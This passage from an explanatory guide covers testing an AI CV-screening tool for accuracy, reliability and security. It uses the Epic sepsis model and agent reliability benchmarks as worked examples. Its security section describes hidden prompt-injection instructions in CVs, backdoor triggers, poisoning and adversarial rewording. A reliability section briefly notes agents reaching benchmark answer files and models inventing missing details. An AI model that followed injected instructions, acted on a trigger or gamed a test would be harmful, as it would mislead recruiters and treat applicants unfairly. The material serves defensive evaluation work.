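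Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under a definition common in research (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the one used for US hospital quality reporting (2,366 cases) and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance (3,881 cases). "Qualified" is no easier to define than sepsis, so the seller should have at least two recruiters judge each test application separately and publish how often they disagreed.

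### Leaked test data

Test data leak into training when the developer uses the test cases, or close copies of them, to build the model. The model may then reproduce answers it has memorised. For example, the tool might recommend 80% of the qualified applicants who were not in its training data and all of those who were. If half the qualified applicants in the test set had leaked into training, the test would show a sensitivity of 90%.

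Leaks are easy to cause by accident. If one person applies for two jobs, a random split can put one application in the training data and the other in the test data. Splitting by applicant prevents this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about several skin images from one patient, but add that splitting by patient makes it harder to balance image characteristics. A file can also reveal the answer, for instance if a recruiter added "invited to interview" to its name.

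Leaks are harder to rule out with language models, because a company that buys a model usually can't inspect its training text. That text might include any collection of CVs that was once public. Private applications that arrived after the model's training ended are much safer test data. Dutta and colleagues' training and test data were similarly separated in time. Their hospitals trained the sepsis model on visits from early 2023, and the researchers tested it on visits from March to August 2024.

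### Setting the pass mark

When a provider sets a pass mark, it decides how much harm it will accept. If it requires a sensitivity of 90%, it accepts that the tool may reject 100 qualified people a year at this employer.

Human performance is a natural comparison, but the provider must say whether that means an average recruiter or the best one. The accuracy required also depends on the tool's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a system replacing a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might need less accuracy. By the same reasoning, a shortlisting tool that only changes the order in which a recruiter reads every application could have a lower pass mark than one whose rejections nobody reads. If the recruiter stops halfway down the list, however, the remaining applications are in effect rejected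 unread, and the tool would need the higher pass mark.

The criterion also has to include a rule for handling statistical uncertainty. Suppose the pass mark for sensitivity is 85% and the tool recommends 90 of 100 qualified test applicants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%. The tool passes if only the measured value has to exceed 85%, but fails if the whole interval has to. With 900 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92% and the tool passes either way. The stricter rule is better for a high-risk system, because a provider could benefit from testing on too few cases under the lenient one.

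The Act gives little guidance on what accuracy threshold to use. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing them. They expect harmonised standards to prescribe a procedure and leave the value judgements to providers. They also argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. That argument is convincing for the high-risk class as a whole, but less so for a single use such as CV screening, where a regulator could at least set a minimum.

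### How many tests without a failure are enough

Some failures, such as an application never reaching the recruiter, should be so rare that the team expects to see none. A run of successful tests is evidence that a failure is that rare only if the run is long enough.

Let R be the success rate the team wants to demonstrate. If each test succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the probability of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The team wants a system with a success rate of R or worse to have only a small chance of passing. If C is the desired confidence, that chance must be at most 1 − C:

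Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is below 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient number of tests is therefore

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

To show 99% success with 95% confidence, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, so the team needs 299 tests without a failure. The numbers grow quickly as the claim gets stronger:

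| Success rate to show | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A system with a 99% success rate would still lose 100 of the employer's 10,000 applications every year. Demonstrating 99.9%, or at most ten lost applications, takes about ten times as many tests. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a true success rate of 99% or lower would pass the run at most 5% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% probability that this system is good enough.

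Good systems often fail such a test. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. A team can plan from the start to allow one failure, which raises the requirement to 473 tests. It can't switch to that plan after seeing a failure, because a bad system would then get two chances to pass. If the team repairs the fault, it needs to test the new version from the start.

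The formula assumes that tests are independent, meaning that if the team already knows the overall success rate, one test's result doesn't help them predict the next. Three hundred CVs made from one template may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they provide much less information than 300 independent tests. Running one CV 300 times measures consistency, which is part of reliability. Dutta and colleagues had a related problem because some patients visited hospital more than once, and they allowed for this when calculating their intervals.

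The formula also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Processing 299 PDF files without an error is not evidence that the system can handle photographed CVs. The formula is useless for the recommendations themselves, because a tool that is right 94.5% of the time has practically no chance of getting 299 in a row correct. Testing the recommendations requires an error rate with a confidence interval.

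### What happened when hospitals tested Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows several of these problems. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which estimates risk from a weighted sum of facts about a patient, and it updated its score every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

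In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in its own hospital, which found an AUROC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's cut-off, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and precision 12%. The model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. These figures imply an accuracy of about 80%. A model that never raised an alert would have scored about 93%, because only 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

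Epic replied that the cut-off was relatively low, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that the researchers' analysis did not account for the tuning required before real-world use. The cut-off affects the number of false alarms but cannot explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any cut-off.

Differences in the reference answers explain more of the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan team's. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after clinicians had already acted. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but thinks that definition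 has little clinical use.

The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions could partly reflect that suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

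The Epic sepsis model had similar results outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three external studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

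Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues, who include members of the 2021 team, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

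Precision remained low, as only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the cut-off at each site was set to find 60% of sepsis cases. That cut-off ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Sepsis was much rarer among patients at the site with the highest AUROC, 0.92, so its precision was 20%, compared with 26% at a site with an AUROC of 0.85.

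The improvement has caveats. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff could also see the new model's alerts, which may have prompted the tests and antibiotics used to define sepsis. That would inflate the score, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the model. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model saved lives. They advise every hospital to validate it locally, and report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

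## Testing reliability: repeated runs, disturbances and predictable failure

Accuracy is an average over many cases, so it can stay the same while individual results change. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 computer tasks twice and completed 52.5% in each run. In the second run, 24 successes became failures and 24 failures became successes, so 17.3% of the tasks had a different result. If the shortlisting tool varied in the same way, its seller could report the same accuracy every month while the tool recommended different people.

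A reliable system behaves consistently, withstands ordinary disturbances, fails predictably and limits the harm its failures cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls these four dimensions consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and draws them from safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries. "Safety" here covers only how often a system breaks its operating rules and how serious the consequences are. The paper leaves out deliberate attacks, which belong to security testing.

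Their measures are for AI agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. The shortlisting tool takes fewer steps, but most of the measures apply to it too.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use that definition because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure for a general-purpose agent, which tasks it will be given, or under what conditions. The provider of a system with a narrow intended purpose, such as a hiring tool, can specify all three.

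### Consistency over repeated runs

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times without changing anything and record the share of runs that succeed, p. The task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The system's score is the average over all tasks:

Outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Suppose two tools each recommend 90% of the employer's 1,000 qualified applicants. The fixed-error tool always rejects the same 100 people. The random-error tool gives every applicant a 10% chance of rejection on each run.

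| | Fixed-error tool | Random-error tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in a single run | 900 | About 900 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| Recommended in all five runs | 900 (90%) | 1,000 × 0.9⁵, about 590 (59%) |
| Recommended in at least one of five runs | 900 | Almost all 1,000 |

A single accuracy test cannot show the difference between these tools. The fixed-error tool is easier to repair, because a tester can study the 100 rejected people and may find that most of them trained abroad. But its consistency doesn't make the errors acceptable. Until someone repairs the tool, it is worse for those 100 people, because every employer that used it would reject them.

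Pass^k is the share of tasks that succeed in all k runs, and pass@k is the share that succeed in at least one. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep the one that works. It is the wrong measure for the recruiter, who could pick the correct run only by already knowing which applicants were qualified.

With only five runs, the plain formula makes a system look more consistent than it is. About 59% of applicants would get five recommendations in a row from the random-error tool and so score 1 by luck. If c is the true consistency and K the number of runs, the average measured score is c + (1 − c) / K. For the random-error tool, this is 0.64 + 0.36 / 5 = 0.712. A tester can remove the bias by calculating (K × score − 1) / (K − 1), which gives (5 × 0.712 − 1) / 4 = 0.64.

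Rabanser and colleagues use the uncorrected formula because, according to their online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, they want to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate the results of others. A provider usually wants to know about future runs, so it should apply the correction. The dashboard also reports that an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Outcome-consistency figures from the paper's first version are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

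Two other measures of consistency concern how the agent reaches its result. For trajectory consistency, testers compare how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs, and in what order the actions occur. Trajectory consistency matters when an auditor has to follow what an agent did. For resource consistency, testers divide the standard deviation of each quantity, such as cost or time, by its mean, average the results, and convert the average x into a score of e⁻ˣ. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, the score is about 0.61.

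### Rewording, changed formats and faults

Robustness tests compare accuracy with and without a disturbance:

Robustness = accuracy with the disturbance / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues test three kinds of disturbance separately.

To test rewording, GPT-4o, a language model, writes five versions of each instruction that keep its meaning but imitate real users' abbreviations, typing errors and unfinished sentences. The seller of the shortlisting tool could run the same test on job descriptions, because two managers will describe the same vacancy differently. The applications should stay the same, so that any change in the recommendations comes from the wording.

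Testers change the format of the information the agent receives without changing its content. In a flight database, "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" might become "flightNumber". For a hiring tool, testers might convert a CV from PDF to Word, write its dates differently, or put education before work experience.

Fault injection means making the agent's tools fail on purpose. Testers place a software layer between the agent and its tools, and this layer triggers a fault with a probability of 0.2 on each tool call. About 90% of the faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, which produce obvious errors. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

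The agent receives far fewer faults than the rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software layer retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The probability that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) return a fault to the agent. An incomplete, malformed or empty response reaches the agent in about one call in 500.

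Those rare responses are the most important ones for a hiring tool to handle. If the software that extracts text from a CV times out, somebody will probably notice, but if it drops a page, nothing will look wrong. A tester for the seller should therefore inject many more incomplete files than this experiment did.

### Confidence compared with outcomes

A system is predictable if it reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. After each task, the testers ask the agent to rate its confidence that its answer is correct, from 0 to 100. They rescale the rating to between 0 and 1 and compare it with the outcome, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure.

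There are three scores:

- Calibration shows whether stated confidence matches actual success rates. Testers group the tasks by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, average the gaps in proportion to group size, and subtract the result from 1.
- Discrimination shows whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. It is the AUROC from accuracy testing, applied to the agent's confidence.
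- The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)².

Good calibration alone can be useless. Suppose a tool that is right 90% of the time states 90% confidence for every application. Its calibration is a perfect 1, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance, so the recruiter cannot tell which recommendations to check. Now suppose it states 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Calibration falls slightly, to 0.925, but discrimination rises to 1 and the Brier score rises from 0.91 to 0.99. The recruiter could find every error by checking only the 10% of applications with low confidence.

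An agent's self-reported confidence is a crude measure, but Rabanser and colleagues chose it because customers of the leading AI companies generally can't inspect a model's internal calculations, and training a separate predictor requires labelled data. A hiring company would face the same constraints.

### How often rules are broken, and how badly

For safety, the testers write down rules such as "verify the customer's identity before opening an account". GPT-4o then reads the full record of each run, looks for violations and rates their severity. The testers convert the ratings into weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity, and count only the worst violation in each run. The score is:

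Safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A system with a safety score close to 1 can still do a lot of harm. If the shortlisting tool broke a rule on 2% of applications, with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score would be 0.99, but it would break a rule on 200 of the employer's 10,000 applications each year.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into an overall reliability score but exclude safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) supports this choice, noting that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It also adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that retain memory or act on the outside world.

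### What the experiment with 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each task from two benchmarks five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in its choice of words. Results still varied. One cause was small differences in how busy servers carry out calculations.

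The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. In the second, τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer, changes bookings or issues refunds, and passes if the final database matches the correct one.

Only 26 of the 50 airline tasks were usable, because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned-up airline tasks lists answer keys that contained the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the airline's policy forbade, and tasks that asked for impossible changes on past dates. An agent that correctly refused a forbidden cancellation would have failed the task.

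Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy substantially and improved predictability and safety for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't improve uniformly. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) argue that researchers need to separate real gains in capability from corrections of earlier measurement errors.

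Princeton researchers found a different flaw in GAIA. Agents could open a file containing the answers, learn the benchmark's name from a file path, and look up answers on websites that hosted copies. The researchers fixed all three problems for the final version of the paper.

The next table compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

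| Measure | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
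| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy on GAIA almost doubled, while outcome consistency barely changed. Rabanser and colleagues also found that, across all 15 models, accuracy rose steadily over 24 months but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured.

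Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Larger models may vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency score was 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order.

Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults and changed formats, but the result for faults is weak evidence because so few faults reached the agents. The models differed much more in their robustness to rewording, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can pursue a completely different web search.

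The robustness ratio can also make a weak model look better than it is. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that early model a robustness of 0.98, but its accuracy was only 20.5%, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Those models now estimate more accurately how often they are right, but they are no better at recognising which of their answers are wrong. A recruiter deciding which recommendations to double-check needs a model that can recognise its wrong answers.

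Recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, though this is partly because of how they label the scores. A score of 6 to 8 out of 10 is "high" in the judge's instructions, with exposure of personal data as an example, but medium in the safety formula. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.60.

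These results come from two benchmarks that cover a small part of what agents do, and neither involves hiring. τ-bench's results rest on only 26 airline tasks, so each task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The researchers used one agent design (the software that gives the model its instructions and tools) for each benchmark, and a different design could produce different results. Safety was judged by a language model, which can make mistakes, and the researchers list human checks as future work. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

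### Newer models

In late November 2026, Princeton's dashboard still showed the same 15 models, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude 5 models. Several later papers tested such models, but mostly using only repeated runs.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used the most repetitions, running 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. A run passed only if the final records were correct and nothing else had changed. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs per auditing task.

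| Source | Model | Success in one run | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
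| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |

Claude Opus 5 is much closer to the fixed-error tool than to the random-error one. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on each task, it would complete only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. But about 71% of its successful runs came from tasks it completed every time. For Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, the figure is about 21%. Qwen completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration that showed only its best attempts would be very misleading.

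A model that is consistent at one kind of work may be less consistent at another. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on nine, although Claude earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47 against 36). On the auditing tasks, Claude succeeded in every run far more often than GPT-6 Astra. The seller of a hiring tool therefore can't rely on a model's reputation for consistency and has to repeat the test on job applications.

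Single runs also make benchmark results look more reliable than they are. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so a single run could have shown either a pass or a failure on each of the other 12.

### Whether enough capability makes these tests redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own tests because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

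If runs are independent and average accuracy is a, the share of tasks that succeed in all k runs must lie between aᵏ and a. The random-error tool is at the lower end of that range and the fixed-error tool at the upper end.

| Accuracy in one run | Possible share of tasks that succeed in all five runs |
|---|---|
| 70% | 17% to 70% |
| 90% | 59% to 90% |
| 99% | 95% to 99% |

Repeated runs add little when accuracy is 99%. But with the shortlisting tool's statistical accuracy of 94.5%, the share of applications that would get the correct recommendation every time could be anywhere from about 75% to 94.5%, or roughly 7,500 to 9,450 of the 10,000. That range is too wide for the seller to skip repeated runs.

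In some studies, more accurate models also tend to be more reliable. On Princeton's dashboard, the six most accurate models are also the six most reliable overall. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building video games, models ranked similarly by success in a single run and by success in all five runs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Accuracy may be enough for someone who only wants to choose the better of two very different models.

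Part of this agreement comes from the formulas. A system that states the same confidence for every task, equal to its actual accuracy, gets a Brier score of 0.76 at 60% accuracy and 0.91 at 90% accuracy, even if it is no better at spotting its own errors. The Brier score makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so higher accuracy raises overall reliability almost automatically.

The individual measures agree with accuracy much less. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku had an accuracy of 12.9% but an outcome consistency of 0.84, because it failed most tasks every time. The most accurate model, at 79.2%, had the same consistency. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GLM-5.2 was much less accurate than GPT-6 Astra but more often succeeded in every run. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times each on tasks requiring long sequences of calls to other software. The models'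 rates of success in at least one run differed by only seven percentage points, but their rates of success in all five runs differed by 44 points.

The sceptic's argument is weakest on robustness, because even 99% accuracy on clean files is no evidence about damaged ones.

### When consistency is not the aim

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A tool for brainstorming should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible one would find another way. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users can weight the dimensions differently or leave some out.

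The reply is reasonable if the provider chooses its measures in the validation plan, before it sees any results. For the shortlisting tool, consistent recommendations matter a great deal, because two identical applications should get the same result. The order in which the tool reads a CV matters only if someone needs to reconstruct how it reached a recommendation.

### Setting limits for a hiring tool

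*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately, setting minimum results before the runs, and adding runs where results vary or mistakes would be serious. Separate minimums are also better than one overall score for a hiring tool, because an overall score can hide a weak result. For example, GPT-5.5's overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA includes an outcome consistency of 0.60.

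The seller could start with 300 varied applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, and run each one five times. It should report how many applications received mixed recommendations, because an employer will understand "24 of 300 applications changed" more easily than a consistency score. It could then repeat the runs with reworded job descriptions and converted files, again counting each recommendation that changes, because changes can cancel out in the robustness ratio, as they did for GPT-5 mini.

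For fault tests, the seller needs to define the right response as well as the right recommendation. If a page is missing, the tool should report the problem to the recruiter and make no recommendation. It may not do so by default, because Albayaydh and colleagues describe research in which models tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. A tool that guesses the contents of the missing page should fail the fault test, even if it recommends the right person and would therefore be scored as accurate.

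## Testing security: deliberate attempts to change what the system does

Security testing measures how well a system resists people who are trying to make it fail, such as an applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the language model to recommend them. By contrast, accidents such as a CV losing a page in conversion will probably happen about as often next month as they did this month.

The error rate from an accuracy test doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed, because the test uses a random sample of applications and attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the invented shortlisting tool recommend any applicant. A random test of 299 wordings has a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker will try likelier wordings, continue after each failure, and then use the successful wording every time. If the attacker posts it online, anyone can use it.

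Attackers also adapt to defences. If the seller blocks one phrase, they try another. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads a system's replies can learn where its defence fails. A fixed list of test prompts doesn't change in response to those replies.

### The attacks that Article 15(5) names

Article 15(5) requires technical solutions, where appropriate, against attacks on "AI-specific vulnerabilities". It lists four kinds of attack. Nolte and colleagues describe them using a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute.

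| Attack | What the attacker does | Example in the shortlisting tool | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | Someone slips false "successful" applications into the past decisions used for training | Where the records came from, and how far a few planted ones change the recommendations |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates the model or a ready-made part of it | A downloaded model recommends anyone whose CV contains a secret trigger word | Whether the model files come from a trusted source and nobody has altered them |
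| Adversarial example (model evasion) | Makes a small change to an input that greatly changes the output | An applicant swaps a few words for synonyms and moves from rejection to recommendation | Whether a deliberate search finds small changes that reverse rejections |
| Confidentiality attack | Extracts information about the training data, the model or its instructions | Someone gets the tool to reveal a past applicant's details | Whether testers can extract invented records that they planted in the training data |

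A poisoned model can score well on an accuracy test because it misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger. A seller who builds on another company's language model therefore has to rely partly on that company's evidence that nobody tampered with the model.

Testing with adversarial examples resembles the rewording tests used for reliability, but testers look for the worst wording instead of averaging over ordinary ones. A tool could give the same recommendation for 99% of rewordings and still have a serious security problem if applicants can find the other 1%.

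The article also lists "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows an instruction in text that it was only supposed to process. The shortlisting tool's model receives the seller's instructions and the applicant's CV as a single text, and nothing strictly prevents it from following an instruction in the CV.

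Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection, but its list is not exhaustive. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282 (available in part from iTeh Standards), defines two forms of prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types the instruction into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it in data that the system reads later, such as a document or web page. A hidden instruction in a CV is indirect, since the applicant never interacts with the tool directly.

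The damage depends on what the tool can do. If it reads one application at a time and only returns a recommendation, an attacker can change little besides that recommendation. If it reads several applications together, one applicant might lower a rival's chances. If it can also send email, an attacker might get it to forward other people's CVs.

A successful attack can be hard to spot afterwards, because the attacker can also use the hidden instruction to request a convincing reason for the tool's recommendation. A recruiter who saw "five years of relevant experience" would have no cause for suspicion unless they checked the CV.

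### From threat model to retest

Security testing starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and do. The most likely attacker of the hiring tool is an applicant who wants an interview. Others include a competitor who wants to copy the model, a thief looking for personal data, and an employee who can change the training records.

The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access: an attacker may know everything inside the model, see its scores for possible outputs, or see only its final output. An applicant normally sees even less, perhaps just a rejection letter. However, the applicant could practise on a trial version of the tool, or on the public model inside it if the seller has named that model. The seller should therefore assume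 that some attackers can see the recommendations and know how the defences work.

The work can then proceed in this order:

1. List the assets and the access points. Assets include the recommendations, applicants' data, the model and its instructions. Access points include uploaded files, links in a CV, training records, staff accounts and software updates.
2. Run known attacks from public collections. These tests are cheap, and a tool that fails them needs repair before anyone pays for specialists.
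3. Give specialists time to attack the tool adaptively, with details of its defences. They should study each failure and change their approach, by hand and with automated tools.
4. Attack the surrounding software. The program that extracts text may pass on words that no human reader would see, and a link in a CV may lead to a page that the applicant can change after submission.
5. Repair the weaknesses, then repeat both the successful attacks and the adaptive search. A repair that blocks only the exact attack will pass the first of these retests and may well fail the second.

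Testers should run the attacks on an isolated copy of the tool with invented applicants. They also need a comparison without the attack. The tool already recommends 5% of unqualified applicants by mistake, so 15 recommendations among 300 unqualified CVs with hidden text would be no evidence that the text worked. Testers would do better to start with applications that the tool rejects in each of several runs, add the attack, and count how many the tool then recommends.

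Draft prEN 18282 follows a similar sequence. According to its contents list, the provider identifies the relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then selects measures and tests them. The testing clause covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests, red-team tests (in which specialists play the attacker), assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. The draft covers only AI-specific security, so the provider still has to test passwords, servers and networks under other standards.

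The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. It states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets providers use alternative measures that they justify in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but two providers may have very different evidence that they meet the same duty.

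### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate is usually the share of attempts that succeed. A low rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

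| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |

An applicant usually gets one attempt per vacancy, but an attacker with a trial account may get thousands. A hundred applicants who copy the same trick also make a hundred attempts between them.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of that Anthropic model, released in 2025, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The results would fit a pattern in which each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. The true pattern is probably more complicated,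 but some targets were clearly much harder to break than others. The seller should therefore report how many job types and file formats the testers broke at least once, as well as the average success rate.

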